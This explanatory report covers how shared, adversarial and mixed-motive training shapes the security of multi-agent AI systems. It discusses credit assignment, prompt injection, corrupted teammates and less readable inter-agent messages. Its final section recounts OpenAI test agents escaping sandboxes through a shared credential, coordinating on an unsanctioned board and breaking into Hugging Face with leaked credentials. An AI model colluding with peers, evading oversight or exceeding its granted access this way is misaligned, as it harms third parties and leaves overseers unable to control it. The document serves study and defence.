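# Cooperative and adversarial training of multi-agent AI systems, and its effects on their security

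## Agents, rewards and shared access

A multi-agent AI system is a group of two or more AI agents that affect one another by exchanging messages or by changing things they share, such as files, databases and accounts. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Most current agents run on large language models, so their messages can be ordinary prose. Developers can train agents to earn a reward together, to withstand attackers, or to pursue goals that partly conflict. They usually choose the training to improve performance, but it also influences which requests an agent carries out and whose losses affect its choices. These effects matter for security once several agents hold the same passwords or write to the same files. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) uses the term multi-agent security for the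 study of threats that arise or grow when agents interact.

In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts and assigns each part to a subagent. If a company wants a new feature in its app, the orchestrator might have one subagent write the code and another test and release it. The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents should act. The two subagents are peers, meaning that they belong to the same system and neither is the other's user or operator. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared three layouts: a star, in which everything passes through the orchestrator; a chain, in which each agent hands its output to the next; and a mesh, in which agents write to each other directly. They point out that a subagent often sees only a narrow instruction and little of its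 purpose, so it may be unable to tell that a harmless-looking step serves a harmful task.

### Policies and rewards

An agent's policy is the rule that fixes how likely it is to take each possible action in each situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far, including its instructions and the results its tools have returned, and the action is the next message or tool call. Reinforcement learning is a way of improving a policy by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. Formally, as Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

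r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The usual model for several agents is a Markov game. At each step every agent acts, their combined actions determine what happens next, and each agent receives its own reward. The reward for a policy depends on the other agents' policies, which also change during training. Theorists therefore often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium can still be a bad result for every agent in the game, and it guarantees nothing for people outside it.

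Training objectives for groups of agents fall into three types, according to how the agents' rewards relate to each other. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) takes this division from Thomas Schelling's 1960 work.

Under a shared reward, every agent receives the same score for the team's result, so R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N. Because the agents then have identical preferences over outcomes, the team can be modeled mathematically as a single decision-maker. In zero-sum training, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two agents, one agent's gain is the other's equal loss. Chess and Go have this form, and so does much training for robustness, where the developer pits an agent against an opponent that is rewarded for making it fail. If both sides keep learning and adapting to each other, the method is called co-training. Mixed-motive training covers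 the many remaining cases, in which each agent has its own reward and the rewards partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two purchasing agents negotiating for different companies may both be rewarded for reaching a deal, while each is also rewarded for getting its own company a better price.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) found that games of pure common interest and mixed motives make up the vast majority of a standard catalogue of games, while machine-learning research leaned towards games of pure conflict. Pure conflict attracted researchers partly because two-player zero-sum games have solutions that a computer can find efficiently and that guarantee a minimum result against any opponent.

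### One weight for three objectives

For two agents a single formula covers all three families. Let R_i now stand for what agent i's own part of the work earns, and R_j for what its peer's part earns. The developer trains agent i on

R_i + w·R_j

and trains the peer on the mirror image, R_j + w·R_i. At w = 1 both agents receive the same sum, which is a shared reward. At w = −1 agent i receives R_i − R_j and the peer receives R_j − R_i, and the two cancel out to zero. At w = 0 each agent is indifferent to the other's result. Indifferent agents can still clash, of course, if both need the same machine, so w = 0 normally gives a mixed-motive game, as do the values between the extremes.

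*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses a general version of this two-agent formula for groups of any size, in which the weight applies to the average reward of the other agents. Mutual opposition still corresponds to a weight of −1, but full cooperation among n agents needs a weight of n − 1. In a team of five, a shared reward therefore takes a weight of 4, whereas an agent that values its peers' average reward as much as its own has a weight of only 1.

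An early experiment shows how much difference w can make. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) had two neural networks play the video game Pong, each controlling one paddle. A player who missed the ball always lost 1 point, and the researchers varied the other player's reward from +1, as in the ordinary game, to −1. If a player's own reward is −1 for a miss and 0 for a score, the scorer's trained reward is −w. The experiment therefore covered the formula's whole range, from w = −1 to w = 1, without changing the game or the learning method.

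At w = −1 the trained players hit the ball about 7 times per point and served quickly. At w = 1 they averaged about 655 hits, though the number varied enormously because some rallies hardly ended, and they sent the ball almost flat across the screen. Rallies were shortest at w = 0, at about 4 hits, and the average jumped from about 6 at w = 0.5 to about 410 at w = 0.75. From w = 0 upwards, a player could earn no reward above zero, so the networks learned to avoid serving, and the game restarted mostly when a random move launched the ball. These were small networks in a simple game, and the thresholds will not carry over to language models, but the experiment isolates the reward as the cause.

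Developers have good reasons to choose a positive weight. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied games based on the Stag Hunt. In that game, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries alone gets nothing, so both may settle for hares. Training just one agent partly on its partner's reward raised the chance that the group settled on the good outcome, and could also raise that agent's own long-run payoff.

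### Two agents and a deployment key

An invented example shows the effect of the weight when agents share access to something that matters to others. Agents A and B work at a software company and share a deployment key, which lets its holder put new code on the company's live servers. Another team, which neither agent works for, runs its service on the same servers.

A can do B a favour by using the key to release B's change before anyone has reviewed it. A loses 1 in time and B gains 5, but the change breaks the other team's service, a loss of 20. A can instead lock B out by replacing the key and keeping the new one, in which case A loses 1 and B loses 5. The last three columns give R_A + w·R_B, the value of each act in A's training.

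| Act | A's own reward | B's reward | Outside team | w = 1 | w = 0 | w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | −1 | +5 | −20 | 4 | −1 | −6 |
| Lockout | −1 | −5 | not counted | −6 | −1 | 4 |

If doing nothing is worth 0, full cooperation rewards one harmful act, the favour, and discourages the other, the lockout. Full opposition does the reverse. The favour leaves everyone worse off by 16 in total, but A still gets a training reward of 4 at w = 1. The reward would be the same if the outside team lost 2,000, because the formula has no term for that team.

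The favour gives A a total reward of −1 + 5w, which is positive when w is above 0.2. The lockout gives −1 − 5w, which is positive when w is below −0.2. Between those values, A is rewarded for neither act. Setting w = 0 therefore discourages both, but only because each act lowers A's own reward by 1. If the lockout also let A finish its own work sooner, for a net gain of 1, A would be rewarded for it even at w = 0.

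More elaborate methods for making agents considerate can leave the same gap. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gives each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the rest of its group, and adjusts its reward by how far the actual division differs from that target. The group still includes only the players, so the developer would have to add a term to count the outside team. With a weight v on that team's result, the favour at w = 1 is worth 4 − 20v, which is negative once v exceeds 0.2. This is difficult in practice because somebody has to know during training that the other team exists and measure what it loses.

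The example shows only what the reward encourages. Whether a real agent learns either act and uses it on a live server also depends on whether it tries the act in training and how far its training carries over.

### Credentials and the confused deputy

The deployment key is a credential, meaning a key, token or password that lets its holder use a system. Permissions determine what the holder may do there, such as read a file, change it or release code. Least privilege is the principle of giving each user or program only the access that its present task needs. Under least privilege, A and B would hold separate keys, each of which would work only on its owner's service and could not cancel the other. Neither the favour nor the lockout would then be possible, whatever the value of w.

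How to apply this to agents is still under discussion. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), at the US standards institute NIST, requested comment on the question in a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists releasing code to production as an example of what agents do.

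Even a program that needs all its access can misuse it on someone else's behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, although the user had no direct access to that file. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own and the user's. It had no way to state which one it was using for a given request. His remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it, so that users can hand over only the access they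 have.

Language models make the problem worse because they receive instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text instructing the screening model to approve it. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model has no such separation, and David C concludes that the flaw may never be fully fixable. He advises designers to limit what a model can do after a successful injection, and passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

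Under this rule, once agent A has read a message from agent B, A may do only what B is allowed to do. If B's message quotes an email from a stranger, A may do only what the stranger is allowed to do. A system that follows the rule loses much of the convenience that people connect agents for.

### Where the harm starts

The same damage can have three sources. An outside attacker controls none of the agents and works through what they read or through an ordinary user account. A compromised member is an agent inside the system that an attacker has taken over, so its messages reach the others through a channel they already rely on. Agents may also misbehave without any attacker. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent language-model systems, divides attackers more finely, separating those who control outside content from those who act as users,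 and those who control a member from those who control a shared component such as the coordinator or the common memory.

Schroeder de Witt uses games as examples of misbehaviour without an attacker. In OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek, players given only a competitive reward learned exploits. In games with hidden roles, agents learned to manipulate their teammates' beliefs and betray them, though nobody had trained them specifically to deceive. A case outside games occurred in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

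Unsanctioned coordination means agents working together through a channel or for a purpose that their operator did not allow. It is collusion if it benefits the agents at the expense of a principal or a third party. In a correlated failure, many agents make the same error at once, without needing to coordinate, because they share a model, a context or an environment. Yang and colleagues note that the agents' agreement is then weaker evidence than it appears.

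In the example, B might ask for the favour because a stranger planted the request in a document that B reads, because an attacker is running B, or because the release would finish B's task. The outside team loses 20 in each case. Filtering what B reads would help only in the first case, whereas taking the key away from A would help in all three.

### Objective, prompt and disposition

An explanation of an agent's harmful behavior should distinguish between its training objective, its prompts and its dispositions. The training objective is the quantity that training increases. A prompt is text that the agent receives in use, such as an instruction to cooperate with its peers. A disposition is what the agent tends to do across many situations after training. The Pong players' objective was to lose few balls, and one of their dispositions was to avoid serving.

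Language models show dispositions of this kind towards other agents. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models that could cooperate did not simply maximise their own payoff. The paper describes their behaviour with a parameter, θ, that trades an agent's own payoff against the total for all agents. Among agents in symmetrical positions, θ tended towards 1, the value at which each agent in effect maximises the total. Groups of very unequal agents did not reach that result. The parameter θ resembles w, but a developer sets w before training, whereas θ describes how agents behave and varies with their circumstances.

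Training a model for one purpose can also change how it behaves in other areas. *CoopEval* (2026) cites findings that current training for reasoning makes models less cooperative and more inclined to free-ride. It also distinguishes prompting a model to be cooperative, for example by giving it a prosocial persona, from fine-tuning it (training it further) on moral decisions, and expresses doubt that either will keep models cooperative when they face real incentives not to be.

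Agents' surroundings can also affect how often they complete harmful tasks, even when their training stays the same. Hagag and colleagues gave GPT-4o harmful browser tasks. It completed 10% of them working alone, 31% as an orchestrator with four specialised subagents running the same model, and 5% with a single subagent. The layout made little difference on a smaller set of desktop tasks. A harmful act by a group is therefore weak evidence about how its members were trained. Yang and colleagues recommend removing the link between the agents and seeing whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. Similarly, attributing a failure to training requires comparing agents that were trained differently but have the same prompt and surroundings.

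An observer can't reliably infer an agent's motives from its behavior in one group. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under their model, an observer who knows how much weight an agent gives to others still can't determine the agent's own reward without seeing it act in different groups. In their experiments, attempts to build an altruistic agent could produce an adversarial one when the estimates confused the agent's own reward with the weight it gave to others.

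## Training agents on a shared reward

With a shared reward, the developer doesn't have to decide what each agent's part of the work is worth, and the agents can settle on a division of labour that nobody planned. However, the reward can reinforce an agent's behaviour even when the agent contributed nothing to the success or achieved it by breaking a rule.

### The team objective

For a team of n agents, the trainer looks for the set of policies that gives the highest value of

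J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · R(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ]

Here s is the state of the environment at step t, a₁ to aₙ are the agents' actions at that step, and γ is again the discount on later rewards. E is the average over all random outcomes. R has no agent index because all the agents share the same reward.

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this objective to language models. It leaves out the discount γ and sets a limit on the number of turns in advance. Each agent sees only its own instructions and its own past exchanges. The scoring program can read part of the state, such as the output of external tools, but can't read the rest, which is the user's own situation. The reward depends only on the readable part, so if the agents harm the user without leaving a trace there, the harm doesn't affect training, just as the outside team's loss didn't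 in the deployment-key example.

### One training step

A training step starts with a task, such as a programming problem. The trainer uses the task to write a separate prompt for each agent, and each agent produces several responses. The trainer combines the agents' first responses into one joint attempt, their second responses into another, and so on. The scoring program then gives each joint attempt a single numerical reward. If the task has more turns, the agents receive feedback and respond again. An attempt's return at any turn is the sum of its rewards from that turn onwards.

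The trainer then has to decide how much credit or blame each agent deserves for the result, a problem known as credit assignment. Liu and colleagues use a simple rule they adapted from Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method for training single models. They calculate each joint attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average return from the attempt's return. The trainer then updates every agent, making its responses in an attempt more likely if the advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. All agents in an attempt receive the same advantage, whatever each of them did. If all the attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the agents learn nothing from the task.

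This is a form of centralised training with decentralised execution, in which training uses information about the whole team but each agent later acts only on what it has seen itself. Many earlier methods trained a central network, called a critic, to use every agent's observations and actions to estimate how well the team would do. Liu and colleagues point out that such critics scale poorly to the enormous number of texts that language models can read and write, so they use the group's average instead. Developers can also train each agent separately, but each one then learns while the others are changing, and the process is not guaranteed to settle.

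This arrangement affects security because agents in use lack the information the trainer had. The trainer can see every agent's work and knows the final score. An agent that receives a message from a peer can't use either to check it, so the developer has to build another way if the agent is to check the message at all.

### A successful attempt with a forbidden source

Suppose agent B searches a company's files and agent A uses what B sends to answer a question. The operator has put one folder off limits because it contains other people's confidential work. The team makes four attempts, which score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Many trainers divide by the standard deviation after subtracting the average, which gives normalised advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Liu and colleagues omit the division, so their advantages would be half as large, with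 the same signs.)

| Attempt | What B sends to A | Team score | Advantage for A and B | Score if B sent nothing | B's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background that A does not need | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | An answer copied from the forbidden folder | 1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | An honest report that it found nothing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | An honest mistake that misleads A | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

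In attempt 2, training makes B more likely to copy from the forbidden folder and A more likely to use an answer without asking where it came from. In attempt 3, training makes B less likely to report honestly that it found nothing.

Some of these errors cancel out over many attempts. If B's unnecessary background appears as often in failures as in successes, the updates for it will average roughly zero. But copying reliably raises the score, so further training strengthens it.

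A difference reward is a more precise way to assign credit. For agent i it is

D_i = R(a) − R(a with agent i's action replaced by a default)

where a stands for the actions of the whole team. In this example the default is to send nothing. Calculating D_i exactly means rerunning each attempt once for every agent, so *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) uses a critic to estimate a similar comparison.

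As the last column of the table shows, difference rewards give B no credit for the useless background, no blame for the honest report, and a penalty for the mistake that misled A. But B's only positive reward is for the forbidden act of copying the answer, because that act was decisive. If the trainer normalises B's difference rewards in the same way as the team scores, attempt 2 is worth +1.41 instead of +1, so training encourages B to copy more strongly than before.

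Detecting the copying may not be enough to fix this. Suppose the scoring program detects it and gives attempt 2 a score of 0. Under the team score, both agents then have an advantage of −0.58 for that attempt, although A did nothing forbidden. Under the difference reward, B's result is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as if it had sent nothing. Attempt 4 brings the group's average below zero, so the normalised value for copying is still +0.58. Giving copying a score of −1 would lower that normalised value to −1. The developer therefore has to score a forbidden success lower than an honest failure. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (William Anderson, 2026) warns that rewarding agents for their contribution also gives them a reason to exaggerate it.

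### Training pairs of language models

Liu and colleagues tested their method on two small models that write code together without communicating. A helper writes an auxiliary function, and the main agent writes the function that solves the problem. The reward has levels, and an attempt must satisfy each level before it can earn anything from the next. The scoring program checks whether both functions are present, whether the code is valid, and how many tests it passes. An attempt earns a final bonus if the main function properly uses the helper's function.

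The researchers used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, and CoopHumanEval, their own set of problems that two agents can sensibly divide. Each model in a pair had 3 billion parameters, and the single model had 7 billion.

| System | Tests passed, HumanEval | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval | Cooperation score, HumanEval | Cooperation score, CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 64.8% | 63.4% | – | – |
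| Single model, further trained | 65.6% | 66.7% | – | – |
| Untrained pair, working in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Untrained pair, main agent sees helper's code | 56.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| Trained pair, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| Trained pair, several turns with error reports | 68.4% | 75.0% | 84.9% | 86.3% |

The untrained parallel pair and the trained one-turn pair use the same models in the same layout, so the comparison is good evidence that training caused the difference. The larger change was in the cooperation score, which more than tripled on both sets. On HumanEval, the trained one-turn pair relied on the helper far more often than the untrained pair did, which is unsurprising because the reward includes a bonus for using the helper's work. The trained pair still passed fewer tests than the single model.

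Liu and colleagues found that this bonus caused trouble on problems too simple to divide, because the main agent could get it by merely wrapping the helper's function in another one. They also observe that the main agent can't see the helper's code, so it has to infer what the code does and trust that it is correct.

Training did produce some caution. In some solutions, the main agent added backup code in case the helper's function failed. The researchers say that agents typically fell back on such conservative roles when they had little training data suited to cooperation. Backup code guards against a helper's mistakes, but the experiment did not include a helper that deliberately returned plausible but harmful code, which would be a different problem.

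A second experiment shows how closely a team can fit its output to whatever the developer measures. Two 1.7-billion-parameter models wrote a short and a long summary of the same Reddit post. Training raised their overall score from 23.2% to 94.5%. The score combined the lengths of the summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words, with each additional transition word adding less. Liu and colleagues call these measures simple approximations, and readers would not necessarily find the summaries four times as good.

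### Orchestrators and subagents

A shared score becomes less informative as the number of agents grows. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, explains that a correct final answer can hide a subagent's mistake, and that a wrong one does not mean every subagent failed. The Kimi Team also wanted to avoid the instability of training many agents at once.

It therefore trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model that carried out their subtasks but did not change during training. The orchestrator received their reports in the same way as results from any other tool. Mathematically, this is reinforcement learning for a single agent whose environment contains other agents. The subagents receive no reward, either shared or individual.

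The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final result. The Kimi Team added the other two because the orchestrator tended to fail in two ways. The first, which the team calls serial collapse, is doing all the work itself, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. The second is creating many subagents to earn that reward without dividing the task usefully, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the result.

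The Kimi Team also limits the length of each attempt, measured in what it calls critical steps. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent working in parallel. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the stage counts as 1 + 10 = 11 critical steps, although the agents take 21 steps in total. Splitting the longest job into two parallel jobs of 5 steps reduces the count to 1 + 6 = 7. Adding more subagents that each finish within 6 steps doesn't change the count. The limit therefore encourages the orchestrator to divide the longest job rather than create unnecessary subagents.

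The training tasks involved searching many sources, following several lines of reasoning, reading long documents and downloading many files. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to use subagents, but it learned to do so because a single agent often ran out of steps.

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with subagents. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, its score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and it reached a given level of accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster. Part of the gain on BrowseComp probably came from giving each agent less text to handle, since a single agent that discarded old material when its context filled up scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the group. These comparisons measure the benefit of having subagents. Measuring the effect of training the orchestrator would require comparing it with an untrained orchestrator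 that had the same subagents.

Each subagent works with its own limited context and returns only the outputs relevant to the task to the orchestrator. A malicious instruction in a web page can therefore influence the orchestrator only if a subagent's report includes it. But if a subagent takes its answer from a forbidden source, the report may contain the answer without showing how the subagent got it, and the reward for finished subtasks gives the orchestrator no incentive to check.

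Moonshot AI has kept this training method while making the groups larger. Its *Kimi K2.5* announcement lists up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, which covers the next version, lists 300 subagents and over 4,000 tool calls per task. *Agent Swarm*, a later page that directs users to K3 Swarm, names the same method.

Little comparable information is available about other companies. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that K2.5 was the only industrial system it covered whose developer explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Even for K2.5, the published details were not enough to reproduce the training. For OpenAI's Codex, which runs several coding agents in parallel, the survey relied on product material and did not claim that OpenAI had published a multi-agent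 training objective.

Developers can also freeze the main agent and train the subagents. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), another survey, describes search subagents trained this way. In one system, QAgent, the subagent collects documents and the frozen main agent uses them to answer a question. The subagent receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The survey also describes Gain Beyond RAG, a measure of how much the main agent's answer improves over the one it gives with ordinary document retrieval. This is in effect a difference reward with ordinary retrieval as the default.

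Both rewards encourage the subagent to send whatever makes the main agent answer correctly. Usually this is good evidence, but an answer copied from a forbidden file would work equally well. Training agents as subagents may also change how they respond to requests. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training helped teach its agents to defer to other agents.

### What honest partners leave untaught

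Liu and colleagues say that none of the agents in their teams is self-interested. This is a natural assumption when one developer trains all the agents on the same reward. It also means that the agents never encounter a peer whose messages serve a purpose other than the team's.

A simple calculation shows why this discourages doubt. Suppose an agent can check a peer's message at a cost c, and that acting on a bad message costs L. If a fraction q of messages are bad and the check always catches them, checking is worthwhile when

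q·L > c

With c = 0.02 and L = 1, the agent should check messages when more than 2% of them are bad. If every training partner is honest and accurate, no messages are bad (q = 0), and each check lowers the reward by 0.02. An agent that checked every message at the start of training would gradually learn to stop, even if it would later work in a system where 10% of messages are malicious.

Real training partners make mistakes, so q is rarely zero and the agent may keep doing some checking. But it will learn to look for the mistakes it has encountered, such as code that crashes or search results that miss the question, while an attacker has an incentive to send messages that look correct.

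If granting a peer's request always helps the team's score during training, an agent never gains by refusing. It has no chance to learn that a peer might ask it to use a password for a purpose the password's owner would not accept.

A language model may already have learned to refuse harmful requests from users before its cooperative training begins, and some of that caution may extend to peers. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which would help preserve such habits. Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero to encourage larger changes. They did not test whether the agents became less willing to refuse, so any loss of caution remains conjecture.

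The evidence is much firmer that agents overfit to their training partners, meaning they learn habits that work only with those partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. They receive a reward only if they choose the same lever, and the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

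Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine better levers, determined by chance during training, and always score 1. If one of them then plays with an agent from another training run, the chance that both learned the same lever is one in nine, so the expected score is about 0.11. If all agents had instead learned to choose the tenth lever, any pair of them would score 0.9.

Agents can also learn conventions that fail with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Hu and colleagues report that one type of agent scored about 24 points out of 25 with its training partner, but only about 2.5 with agents of the same type from other training runs. Their method raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 15 by randomly relabelling equivalent features of the game during training,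 such as card colours, so that agents couldn't rely on arbitrary conventions.

Language models share ordinary language, so they will probably work better with unfamiliar agents than these agents did. But they can still learn habits specific to the group they trained with, such as treating a certain form of message as proof that a task is complete. An agent with such habits may misread an honest agent from outside the group or believe an attacker who copies the expected form.

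### When one teammate is corrupted

Experiments with game-playing agents show how badly a cooperative team can fail when one member stops cooperating. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) studied teams that had learned to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. An attacker made one agent choose harmful actions by altering only what that agent observed, while the other agents responded as they had learned to. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

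These figures reflect the loss of a fighter as well as misplaced trust. A small team that loses the use of one fighter would do worse even if its other members doubted everything they were told. Still, although the team won nearly every battle when all its members behaved normally, training on a shared reward had left it with no way to recover from one bad member.

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Blumenkamp and Prorok trained agents to exchange messages in order to explore an area together or find paths without getting in each other's way. The researchers then trained one agent to maximize its own reward. It learned to send manipulative messages and did significantly better than the cooperative agents. The other agents could learn to counter the manipulation, but only through further training with the self-interested agent present.

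Some defences therefore include bad teammates in the training. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train teams in which any agent may turn into an adversary, and the others do not know which one has. In distributed computing, a component with a Byzantine failure may behave in any way, including the worst possible one. The agents learn to estimate from each teammate's behaviour whether it is an ally, and to cooperate accordingly. In StarCraft II and simpler games, the resulting teams withstood several kinds of attack, including some they had not trained against.

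*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a different method with a mathematical guarantee. The agent makes many small random selections from the messages it has received, chooses an action based on each one, and takes the most common choice. The guarantee requires that more than half of the possible selections contain only honest messages.

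Suppose an agent has six peers, two of them corrupted. If each selection contains one message, four of the six selections are clean and the guarantee holds. If each contains two messages, only 6 of the 15 pairs are clean and the guarantee fails. If only one peer is corrupted, 10 of the 15 pairs are clean and the guarantee holds again. Larger selections let the agent combine more information but reduce the number of corrupted peers it can tolerate.

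This defence is of little use to a subagent that receives all its instructions from one orchestrator, because it has no other peers to outvote the orchestrator if it is corrupted. It also fails if most of the peers repeat the same false claim, as they may in a correlated failure. All these experiments used small networks with a limited choice of actions. They show that training can teach agents to resist a bad teammate, but not how much of that resistance a language model would keep when it has a new task and new tools.

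### Token limits and readable messages

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes time and costs money. Anderson argues that subagent training under limits on tokens and turns pressures agents to communicate efficiently, and that their messages may become harder for people to understand and monitor. He offers this as a prediction, without measurements.

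*Kimi K2.5* provides some indirect evidence from Toggle, a method that trains a single model to write less. The trainer first sets a budget for each problem based on the lengths of the model's correct answers. Training then alternates between two phases. In one, correct answers must stay within the budget to earn their reward, but only on problems the model already solves often enough. In the other, the model can write as much as the system allows. The Kimi Team alternates the phases because models trained only under strict limits often failed to make use of extra tokens on harder problems.

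When the Kimi Team applied Toggle to an earlier model, K2 Thinking, the model's output became 25–30% shorter on average with almost no loss of performance. The model repeated fewer checks and wrote out fewer mechanical calculations. The Kimi Team calls these passages redundant, and they mostly were for solving the test problems. But the experiment measured the output of one model working alone, so it did not show whether messages between agents would change similarly.

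In the example with the forbidden folder, B could send A only the number 40, or it could add that the number comes from a particular file and that B has not confirmed it. If A gives the same answer in both cases, the team receives the same reward. Under a strict token limit, the longer message may receive no reward. Training could therefore first remove the words that A, or a person reading the logs, would need to notice that something was wrong.

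Messages can become unreadable even without a token limit. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate in English, and found that the agents drifted from human language when both kept learning. The researchers solved this by freezing one agent, so the other had to keep using language its partner already understood. Moonshot AI's frozen subagents put a similar limit on the orchestrator, although the Kimi Team chose that design for other reasons. If a developer trains both sides of the conversation and drops the penalty for moving away from the original model, as Liu and colleagues did, neither restraint remains.

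## How cooperation learned in training spread at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems together. Each agent had its own task and its own score, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they set up a message board, divided up the work and took risks for one another. OpenAI attributes this partly to training in which its models had learned to cooperate through an official tool.

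### From a missing file to a break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed computer environments with restricted access to the internet. They could install software from an internal package repository, and many used the same credential for it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the message board to a training run on 12 May, when an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note in the repository asking for it. The next day, other agents came across such notes and began to add their own, which the shared credential already let them do.

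By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the repository to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board. A month later, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the repository. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and the board. However, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

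On 4 July the agents' traffic put the repository out of service. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and removed the shared credential from new research jobs. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance.

The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. Some of the tasks are impossible because the vulnerability can't be used that way. On 8 July, agents in these tests started a new board in the rebuilt repository. Two days later, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them for the others. On 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face using these credentials and weaknesses in its own software. By 13 July,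 they had run code on 41 of the company's production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets, and had downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

### Who joined the attack

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Two worked at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on the week of the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

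Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it.

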